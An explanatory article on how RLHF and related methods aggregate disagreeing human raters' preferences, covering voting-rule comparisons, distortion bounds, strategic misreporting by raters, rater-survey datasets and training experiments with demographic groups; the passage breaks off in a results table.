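Ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee either result. If raters compare every whole-dollar answer from 0 to 9 equally often, with ties counting as half a win, the median answer of 1 dollar has the highest Borda score, at 0.60. The scores for 2, 3, 4 and 5 dollars are nearly as high, at 0.59, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.57. Because the differences are so small, a model trained with a moderate β would propose anything from 0 to 5 dollars. A different candidate pool could also change the order.

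### What comparisons cannot reveal about welfare

One natural goal for a company is the highest average welfare, meaning the answer that raters value most on average. Pooled comparisons can't identify it, as the Borda example showed, and this remains true when raters choose with some randomness and so reveal a little about how strongly they feel. Consider two groups of raters whose choices between "yes" and "no" follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

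- In the first group, everyone values "yes" 0.20 more than "no".
- In the second, 60% value "yes" 2.38 more, and 40% value "no" 6 more.

In both groups "yes" wins 55% of comparisons, but the average difference in value favours "yes" by 0.20 in the first group and "no" by 0.97 in the second. The same data can therefore come from groups for which different answers are better. Halpern and colleagues explain that this can happen with any non-linear link between values and choices, because such a link distorts the size of the differences in value.

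Shirali and colleagues give a formula for the distortion. Let Δ be how much more a rater values y than y', Δ̄ its average over raters and Var(Δ) its variance. The share of comparisons that y wins is approximately

σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ''(Δ̄) Var(Δ)

σ'', the second derivative of the logistic function, is negative when Δ̄ is positive. Standard training ignores the variance term, so disagreement makes the preferred answer look less valuable than it is. For example, if half the raters have a Δ of 2 and half have 0, the average is 1, but y wins 69% of comparisons and the fitted reward gap is only 0.80.

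The formula predicts 68.6% here, which is very close, but it fails when raters are polarised. If half have a Δ of 5 and half have a Δ of −3, the average is again 1 and y wins 52% of comparisons, but the formula predicts 0.4%. The variance term is therefore a useful correction for mild disagreement, but it is least reliable on the most contested questions.

Estimating the variance also requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that uses pairs of comparisons from the same rater. They also study the case where every type of user labels every pair of answers. With enough data, one training loss then recovers the policy with the highest average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no loss that trains the policy directly, without a reward model, can use the other pairs and still guarantee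 finding that policy. The alternative is to train separate reward models for different types of user, which takes more resources.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much welfare a company can lose by relying on comparisons, and Halpern and colleagues restate its results. Values run from 0 to 1, and a rater prefers y to y' with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(y'))), where u is the rater's value for an answer and η measures how reliably raters choose what they value more. Distortion is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the chosen policy achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. A distortion of 4 means that, in this worst case, the best policy would give raters four times as much value on average as the chosen one.

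Suppose η is 10, 70% of raters value "yes" at 0.1 and "no" at 0, and the other 30% value "no" at 1 and "yes" at 0. "Yes" wins 51% of comparisons, so a strongly optimised model always says "yes", and the average value is 0.07. Always saying "no" would give 0.30, about 4.3 times as much. If η is 100 and the majority values "yes" at only 0.01, "yes" still wins 51%, but the ratio rises to 43. More reliable raters make the problem worse because their choices show a slight preference as clearly as a strong one. In the first case, a model that gave each answer half the time would reduce the ratio to 1.6.

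Gölz and colleagues prove that, with no penalty for drift, the worst-case distortion of Bradley–Terry training is at least about η when η is large, and at most proportional to η². No rule that gets a single comparison from each rater can guarantee distortion below about η/2. The researchers constructed these worst cases, which show how badly a rule can fail, not how it usually performs.

### The same electorate under other rules

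The table compares the rules using the raters from the Borda example. Of these raters, 55% rank the answers Left (a large rise), Centre (a small rise), Right (no rise), and the other 45% rank them Centre, Right, Left. The table leaves out the penalty for drift and assumes that raters saw all three answers equally often.

| Rule | Resulting policy |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry rewards | All Centre |
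| Majority labels | All Left |
| Nash learning (a maximal lottery) | All Left |
| Population-proportional rule | 55% Left, 45% Centre |
| Max-min | From 9% to 82% Left in the examples below |

When training penalizes drift from a starting model that chooses all three positions equally often, the Bradley–Terry policy is less concentrated on one position. At β = 1 it chooses Centre 55% of the time, Left 33% and Right 12%. At β = 5 it chooses Centre 93% of the time and Left 7%.

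Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. The method searches for a policy whose answers raters prefer at least half the time against any other policy, instead of using a reward model that gives each answer one score. In practice, a model trains against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the result approximates a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that chooses a probability for each option. They favour this rule because it avoids what they see as the Borda count's failures.

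If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks that answer every time, so here the model always answers Left. The lottery produces a spread only when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, while 35% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Such cycles can't occur if raters' preferences follow a single left–right scale, as in the median case above. On an ordinary left–right question, Nash learning would therefore lead to the median position, and the model's answers would not show how divided the raters were.

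*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2026) makes this criticism with two nearly tied answers. If support for one answer moves from just under half to just over half, the Nash learning policy switches from never giving that answer to always giving it. But with one comparison per rater, Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about η/2.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the switch more gradual. Nash learning uses win rates, so if Left beats Centre 55–45, its advantage is only 0.05, compared with a Bradley–Terry reward gap of 0.20. With an even start and β = 20, Left's share is 73% under Nash learning and 98% under Bradley–Terry. β isn't strictly comparable between the two methods, because win rates and rewards have different scales.

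Win rates also limit how much a strong preference can count. Vojnović illustrates this with three agents that have influence weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. The first values answer A 6 points above answer B, and the other two value B 1 point above A. If the outcome depends on weighted rewards, A wins by 1.5 to 0.75. If the agents instead compare answers with one another's current behaviour, no preference can count for more than a 100% chance of winning, and B comes out ahead.

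*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes proportional representation, meaning that each answer's probability should reflect the share of raters who like it best. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares, but they do put an upper limit on each one. Raters whose favourite is y always choose y, so their share can't exceed y's lowest win rate against any other answer. The rule gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit. In the 55–45 electorate, the limits are 0.55 for Left, 0.45 for Centre and zero for Right, which happen to equal the true shares.

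It is less accurate in other cases. In the earlier electorate, 60% favour "yes", 40% favour "no" and everyone's second choice is a both-sides answer. The limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so the model answers "yes" 43% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 29% of the time. The both-sides answer gets this share even though it is nobody's favourite, because the comparisons are consistent with some raters liking it best.

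The main drawback of the proportional rule is that its answers lose more direct comparisons. The researchers tested it on film rankings by 1,297 people. Standard RLHF beat a random choice of film 78% of the time, and Nash learning did so 77% of the time, but both gave some people's favourites no chance of being chosen. The proportional rule won only 60% of the time, but it gave every film at least 49% of the probability that its share of first choices would justify. An extra setting moves the rule gradually towards the majority's choice, but the paper proves that no rule can always pick the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group some representation.

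A practical objection to proportional rules is that people who ask the same question may get different positions by chance. A view that 2% of raters hold may also appear in 2% of answers, even if the other 98% find it unacceptable. Whether that is fair representation or inconsistency depends on what the model is for.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a model fitted to pooled comparisons can have the same total effect on each person's welfare as picking a rater at random for every question and following that rater's choice. They assume that everyone's values are weighted sums of the same features and that the questions in training match those in use. Their model chooses between two answers with the fitted Bradley–Terry probability, as in the case of β = 1 with an even start. The result therefore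 doesn't apply to a model that a developer has pushed further towards high scores.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, chooses the policy that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. This requires knowing which group each rater belongs to and measuring every group's satisfaction on a common scale.

Suppose the larger group values Left at 10, Centre at 1 and Right at 0, and the smaller group values Centre at 2, Right at 1 and Left at 0. The max-min policy gives Left 9% of the time and Centre 91%, so both groups get an average value of 1.8. Adding 8 to all of the smaller group's values changes none of its comparisons, since the differences stay the same. But its members now seem fairly content with any answer, so the max-min policy switches to 82% Left and 18% Centre.

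Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine different types' values that gives the same ranking for every set of values consistent with the data. This rules out max-min and leaves the average as the natural choice. But anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average, so both goals require information that standard ratings don't contain.

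Protecting some people also reduces welfare for others. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model answers, and calculated how several rules would affect them. Maximising average welfare left some people worse off than a model that chose at random, and so did pooled training. Guaranteeing each person a minimum prevented this, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. The calculation simplified preferences to 15 features, and the researchers don't claim that 15 are enough in practice.

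### Raters who vote strategically

The rules also differ in how much raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the wage example, the rater who wants 9 dollars can bring the mean to exactly 9 by claiming to want 39. With the median, the same rater can't gain anything, because any claim above 1 dollar leaves the answer at 1 and a lower claim can only move it further from 9.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2026) use a median to defend reward training against misreporting, in a method called Median-of-MLEs. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the set of reward parameters that best fits the data. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the method as approximately strategyproof, meaning a rater can gain little by misreporting. The simple argument for the median assumes a single scale and raters who always prefer whichever of two answers is closer to their own position. Reward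 models have many parameters, which is one reason to expect only an approximate guarantee.

The population-proportional rule limits manipulation in another way. A group that makes up a share w of raters can never raise its favourite answer's probability above (w + 1)/2, and the limit is often lower. In the 55–45 electorate, neither camp can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting. The smaller camp can still lower the probability of Left, its last choice, from 55% to 38% by claiming to prefer Right to Centre. Centre and Right then have 31% each, which is a gain for raters who like Right nearly as much as Centre. Under the Borda count, a coordinated group of just over 35% of raters could change the winner. In the film experiment, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF and 1.2 points under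 Nash learning. With a setting close to full proportionality, the gain was about 0.1 points.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a randomly chosen rater is fully strategyproof under their assumptions. A rater's report matters only when that rater is chosen, so misreporting can only give them a worse result. Pooled training is also strategyproof if raters never choose by mistake and the model samples directly from the fitted probabilities. Raters can gain by manipulating the Borda count because later optimisation turns a narrow lead into a certain win, so weaker optimisation may also reduce the incentive to misreport.

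Choosing a rater at random can still cause a large loss of welfare on average. If a small group cares intensely about a question and a large majority leans slightly the other way, the chosen rater usually belongs to the majority, and the paper shows that the resulting loss has no upper limit. In its four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, the loss was limited, and it was smaller where raters agreed more.

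## Surveys of raters: how much they disagree and along which lines

The voting examples so far assume a known split, such as 55 raters against 45. Ordinary preference data seldom show how raters split, because developers often collect a single rating per comparison and publish little about who gave it. Researchers have therefore built datasets that link each rating to a profile of the rater, to measure how much raters disagree and whether they divide by country, age or politics.

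### Who picks the model and who has to use it

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their backgrounds and values. Most of them then held conversations with language models, about 8,000 in all, and the researchers steered some of these towards personal values or local controversies. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The US and UK samples roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the dataset as a whole leans White, Western and educated, and it includes only English speakers.

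Preferences differed even among participants who asked the same question, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. The ranking of the models also depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, and a small model from the French company Mistral was seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, since the order of the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 participants.

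Kirk and colleagues then asked what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels of 10 to 100 people from the representative US and UK samples, and other panels of 100 people who were all men, all white or all at least 45. Each panel chose the model it rated highest on average. The researchers measured how well that model suited the whole population and the people the panel left out, using their average ratings of the model and how often they had picked it as their favourite.

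Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Panels drawn from one group also tended to choose models that were worse for everyone outside that group. In the US sample, all-white panels chose models that gave slightly higher average satisfaction across the whole population than representative panels did, but left non-white participants worse off.

No choice of panel could have pleased everybody, because US participants chose even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, against 25% by chance. A model can win fewer than half of these four-way choices and still beat each rival one to one, so there may be a Condorcet winner among the models.

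But the participants were choosing between models, which differ in much more than their positions. Kirk and colleagues found that longer answers scored higher, that phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered the score, and that refusals lowered it further. These and a few similar features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The lower scores for disclaimers and refusals suggest that raters dislike a model that declines to engage, which isn't the same as disliking one that sets out both sides.

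Prolific, the company through which Kirk and colleagues recruited their participants, later ran a much larger study called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports its ratings of 28 models by 23,404 people in the US and UK. Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and picked a winner or declared a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for instance, came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those over 54.

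Politics may affect what people want from a model more than these results suggest. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, most commonly about health, sport and technology, and Democrats and Republicans may well agree about which model answers such requests better. Participants also declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues conclude that open-ended chats rarely give people enough to judge these qualities. Because many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, a shift of one or two places can reflect a very small difference in preference.

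### Answers that raters never see

In both studies, people could choose only among answers that models happened to write. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how narrow that choice is. The researchers, most of them at Meta, commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. One was the default answer of Meta's model Llama. The researchers had prepared the other three, one balanced and two leaning towards opposite ends of a scale of values.

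The analysis uses two scales derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. On the first scale, a person who always picked the traditional answer would score 0, and one who always picked the secular answer would score 1.

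In every country the scores clustered around the balanced answer, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all of the models' scores fell into one combination, secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values.

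The difference in spread is probably somewhat exaggerated. A person's score on one scale is based on about seven choices and a model's on about 21 prompts, so chance alone would scatter the people's scores more widely. But chance doesn't explain why the people's scores centred on balanced answers and the models' scores did not.

This matters for training because models write the answers that raters choose between. When a model produced four answers to a prompt independently, as is usual, at least one leaned traditional in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one leaned towards survival values in 30%. A rater who wanted either kind of answer usually couldn't choose one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help.

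Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called negatively correlated sampling. One model writes all four answers at once and is told to make them "represent diverse values", so once it has included one kind of answer, it is less likely to include another of the same kind. Coverage of traditional answers rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival answers from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither. The researchers used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

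The method widens the candidate pool but doesn't make it neutral. As the Left, Centre, Right example showed, the Borda winner can depend on how often the pool contains an answer that is nobody's first choice. A diversity instruction that produces more of those answers could change the winner even with the same raters.

### Between groups, within groups and within one person

When 60% of ratings favour "yes", the other 40% may come from a different social group, from people within the same group, or from raters who would answer differently another day. The totals from a single round don't show whether raters have fixed views or are undecided and each choose "yes" 60% of the time. If everyone were asked again, raters with fixed views would all repeat their answers, while about 48% of undecided raters would change theirs.

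Comparing disagreement between and within groups requires many people to rate the same items. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100, and recorded the raters' demographics, values, empathy and other traits. They deliberately over-represented borderline prompts. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, and people who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ones. But together, the traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits included.

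These percentages understate the role of traits in disagreement, because much of the variation comes from some prompts being worse than others, as Li and colleagues point out. But even if half of all variation came from differences between prompts, traits would explain only about 5% of the rest, or 14% with interactions. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with the same recorded traits. Recruiting a more varied pool would bring in some missing views, but raters within each group would still disagree.

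How closely disagreement follows demographic lines depends on the task, and the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to it. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several sets of ratings and reports that demographics were strongly related to ratings of toxicity but only weakly to ratings of chatbot conversations' safety, although agreement was similarly low on both. Raters agreed most on politeness, yet race still had a strong effect on their ratings.

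*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) examines when a language model's label for a text matches a given rater's. Disagreement among raters about the text was by far the strongest predictor, ahead of the rater's gender, race or education. This is partly automatic, because when raters split evenly, any label contradicts half of them. Party would presumably matter more in taking a side on the minimum wage than in judging whether a text is harmful or rude.

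Raters also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for PRISM participants who had scored the same exchange more than once. One gave a greeting and its stock reply scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 the other. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that such an answer can look balanced or evasive to the same rater, depending on what the rater is thinking about at the time.

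It is harder to say how common this is. PRISM's main text reports that 136 of 683 pairs of near-duplicate exchanges (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. An appendix gives about 55% for a much larger set of pairs. That set appears to match exchanges by how similar their prompts are. Since participants scored up to four different answers to a prompt, some of the "conflicts" may be between a good answer and a bad one. In the PluriHarms ratings, one researcher judged three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

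The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, but its appendix seems to support a smaller figure. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and recorded whether most of them scored a prompt above the midpoint. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half differed on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them, although only the 17 come from removing inconsistent raters.

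The definition of inconsistency is also open to question. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme such as self-harm, compared with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. But PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and serious prompts, so a rater who gives everything about self-harm a 90 counts as consistent, while one who carefully separates a question about prevention from a request for methods may not. This may partly explain why the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. If so, filtering out the less consistent raters would remove a more permissive way of judging along with some noise.

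The researchers found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well enough to screen people in advance. They also say that repeating questions can't detect when raters interpret a word differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent and still appear to disagree about an answer because they are judging it by different criteria.

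### Simulated raters

Recruiting people from missing groups costs money, so some researchers ask a language model to rate answers as a member of the group would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether this works, using 23 openly available models. The models rated how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale, with and without a profile such as "Black" or "woman" in the prompt. The study compared the probabilities each model gave the five options with the ratings of real people from that group.

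The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and falls by 0.25 if all of a model's ratings are one step away from the group's. When the models were given no profile, their ratings were on average closest to those of White and college-educated raters, and about equally close to those of men and women.

Adding a profile improved 10 of 11 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use as judges, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. The average effect on these models was close to zero, but it differed between groups. Profiles brought them slightly closer to White raters and moved them away from Black raters, by 0.033 on average and 0.074 on offensiveness. The larger shift is equivalent to moving about 30% of a model's probability one step further from Black raters' ratings.

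The table shows why, for the instruction-tuned models. The figures are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and group | Group's difference from the average rater | Model's shift when given the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference when told to answer as a Black person. Women rated the comments almost exactly like everyone else, yet the models became stricter when told to answer as a woman. When told to answer as an Asian person, the models shifted their politeness ratings in the wrong direction. Some demographic profiles brought the models' politeness ratings closer to the human ratings, mainly because the models had initially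 rated the emails as too impolite and almost any profile raised the ratings.

Occhipinti and colleagues studied three tasks in English, with about six human ratings per text, so their estimates for small groups are rough. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Leading commercial models may do better, although model size made no difference to the effect of profiles within the range tested. For now, a developer who fills gaps in a rater pool this way risks training on the model's stereotype of a group and mistaking it for the group's own views.

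### From disagreement to a trained model

Even if two groups of raters have a real and stable disagreement, models trained on their ratings may not differ. The candidate answers may be too similar for the disagreement to show up in the ratings, or the training may be too weak to change either model much.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with candidate answers using an artificial rater. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare answers to PRISM prompts and always choose the one closer to a given value, such as traditional or secular. They then trained two Llama models on its choices, using DPO and other common methods. With independently written answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on the target value only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated answers to the same prompts, the win rate rose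 to between 70% and 90%.

GPT-4o was both rater and examiner in this test, and it rated more single-mindedly than any human would. Experiments that train on different people's ratings, including those in PRISM, can test how much ordinary human disagreement changes a model.

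## Training experiments that change the raters or the way ratings are combined

Researchers can test whether a model picks up differences between groups of raters by training one copy of it on each group's ratings and comparing the copies. They can also keep the same raters and change how training handles disagreements among them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did both in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*.

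The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and some were openly hostile. An open model without safety filtering wrote the answers. The researchers told it to write some of them as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the answers were probably more varied than a commercial chatbot's. About three people rated each answer, and their scores on a given quality differed 85% of the time.

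### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Women gave higher toxicity ratings than men. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals, and Black participants gave higher ones than White participants. Ali and colleagues write that men rated answers "18% less toxic", but this is a difference in odds, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would. Similarly, if half of liberals called an answer emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would, and if half of White participants did, about 59% of Black participants would.

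The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models on each group's ratings. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all were either "uncensored" or had their refusals removed. The two groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and yes or no for emotional awareness. The table gives the differences, pooled over the seven models.

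| Raters | Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o mini counted about five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware. Training on all raters' emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by only 0.083 compared with no training, so the choice of group made a fairly large difference. The choice mattered less for toxicity, which training on all raters' ratings lowered by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

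Liberal and White raters gave the answers lower ratings for emotional awareness, yet their ratings produced the models that scored higher on it. This can happen because DPO uses only which of two answers has the higher rating, not how high the ratings are. Scores of 2 and 3 produce the same training pair as scores of 4 and 5, so one group could rate every answer a point lower than another and still produce the same model. The difference must come from which answers each group ranked higher, or from how clearly and consistently it ranked them.

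Ali and colleagues say that the groups judge harm and emotional quality in fundamentally different ways, but they don't explain why the effect runs in this direction. Consistency within groups doesn't explain it well, because liberals agreed with one another more than conservatives did, while White raters agreed with one another less than Black raters did, at least on toxicity, the quality for which the paper reports agreement. A more likely explanation is that liberal and White raters happened to rank answers more like GPT-4o mini, which has its own standard of emotional awareness. Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar pattern on other tasks, where open models given no demographic profile rated texts most like White and college-educated people. If this explanation is right, the models judged more "emotionally aware" are the ones whose raters had standards closer to GPT-4o mini's. Asking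 members of each group to score the trained models would test this.

The judge also affects how reliable the numbers are. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 85% of them on average. If the other 15% were random errors, they would shrink real differences rather than create false ones, and an observed gap of 0.049 would correspond to a true gap of about 0.07. Systematic errors are more worrying, because a judge that rewards a particular style will favour whichever group's ratings encourage that style. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) reworded its judging prompt and had 5,280 items scored again. Average scores moved by up to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 3, but all four paired differences kept their direction, and three remained statistically significant. The directions of the differences in the table above are therefore probably more reliable than their sizes.

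The groups supplied equal numbers of ratings, but each participant rated five answers drawn at random from 1,761, so the groups' ratings covered different answers. The sample included 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the White–Black comparison used at most that many from each group. Ali and colleagues stress that the results were consistent across seven models. But all seven learned from the same small sets of ratings, so their agreement can rule out a quirk of one model but not one in the sample. The ratings within each group are also likely to be noisy. Because each person rated only five answers, a training pair will nearly always compare scores from two different people, and an answer can lose because a stricter person rated it.

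The experiment shows that liberal and conservative raters produced models with slightly different tones. It doesn't show that the liberal raters' model was more liberal, because nobody asked the models about policy. Conservative raters may well have pushed their models towards conservative positions on gender, since the candidate pool contained answers written from a Republican perspective. Tone and toxicity scores would not detect this.

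### Keeping, averaging or discarding disagreement

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways to handle conflicting toxicity ratings. They don't report the size of each training set, so the label counts in the table are rough estimates based on the paper's totals.

| Method | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
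| Take each answer's most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | about 260 | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information and that majority votes suppress minority views. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority's rating. But it also supplied three times as many labels as majority voting and about twenty times as many as the consensus method. The consensus result in particular may be due to little more than a shortage of data.

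Comparing the averages with the majority vote is more informative, because both use the same number of labels. The averages did much better than the majority vote and almost as well as keeping every rating. But an average also hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 become a 3, just like two ratings of 3. So preserving the split between raters doesn't seem to be what helped. In both of the best methods, every rater's score influences the result.

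The majority vote discarded much of that information because, with about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no most common rating. If one person chooses "strongly disagree", another "disagree" and a third "agree", the method picks one of the three at random. In such cases it is the same as keeping a single rater's score, and the two methods had similar results. It also differs from the majority labels that lead to the Copeland rule, which record a majority's choice between two answers. This experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether majority labels move a model towards the majority's position.

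A second problem is that Ali and colleagues treat a bigger fall in toxicity as a better result, but raters who disagree about toxicity don't all want the same amount of caution. A method that represented them faithfully might reduce toxicity less. To find out whether preserving disagreement helps a minority, researchers would have to measure how satisfied that minority is with the resulting model.

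The comparison of rating scales has a similar weakness. A five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a binary scale by 0.198. But all participants had used the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their ratings afterwards. The binary version dropped every neutral rating. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" also leaves two answers with those ratings tied, so DPO has no preferred answer to learn from. The experiment shows what a developer loses by simplifying existing ratings, but people who see only two options might use them differently. The statistical evidence is also unclear. The paper reports nearly the same p-value for five points against binary (0.0141) as for five points against three (0.0140), although the first gap is more than twice the second.

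Comparing models trained on different ratings suggests that much of the change depended little on which question raters answered. Training only on emotional-awareness ratings reduced toxicity by about 0.146, or 60% of the reduction from training on toxicity ratings. Training only on toxicity ratings improved emotional awareness by 0.068, which was not significantly different from the 0.083 improvement from training on emotional-awareness ratings. The starting models had few safeguards and some candidate answers were vile, so almost any sensible rating would change the models in the same direction. Models in commercial use are very different before such training, and the same ratings might change them much less.

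The training method also made a large difference. Ali and colleagues trained models on both kinds of rating together, once with DPO and once with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model write several answers and rewards those that score above the group's average. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with only 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. The difference in toxicity between the two methods was about four times the difference between women's and men's ratings. However, this may be a poor test of GRPO, which needs a score for every new answer the model writes, and ratings of old answers don't directly supply one.

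### A panel drawn by lottery

Choosing raters from one demographic group at a time shows whether raters matter, but a pool that resembles the public is a more realistic aim. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition to the PRISM ratings. Sortition, a method used by citizens' assemblies, picks people by lottery subject to quotas. The panel had to match the US adult population, within a tolerance, on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could satisfy all these quotas had 145 members.

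Many panels meet the quotas, so the method first works out a lottery over them. The lottery gives the person least likely to be picked as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on. People with the same characteristics have equal chances. If a pool of 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates has to supply a panel of 4 graduates and 6 non-graduates, each non-graduate has a 30% chance of selection and each graduate has a 5% chance.

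Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. The first draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons, with equal weight for each member. The second keeps all 1,394 raters and weights each one by their chance of selection, so in the example a non-graduate would count six times as much as a graduate. The two are closely related. If L_i is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, the loss for a panel S of k people is

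(1/k) Σ_{i in S} L_i

Rater i appears in a share p_i of the possible panels, so the average of this loss over the lottery is

(1/k) Σ_i p_i L_i

which is the weighted loss. Weighting everybody therefore amounts to training on all possible panels at once.

The researchers trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with DPO. For comparison, they also trained models on the ratings from all PRISM raters without weights, and on the sample that PRISM marks as representative of the US. They tested the models against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the five models' answers to every question five times. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. A model's score is the average number of the other four models it beat, so the five scores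 average 2.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
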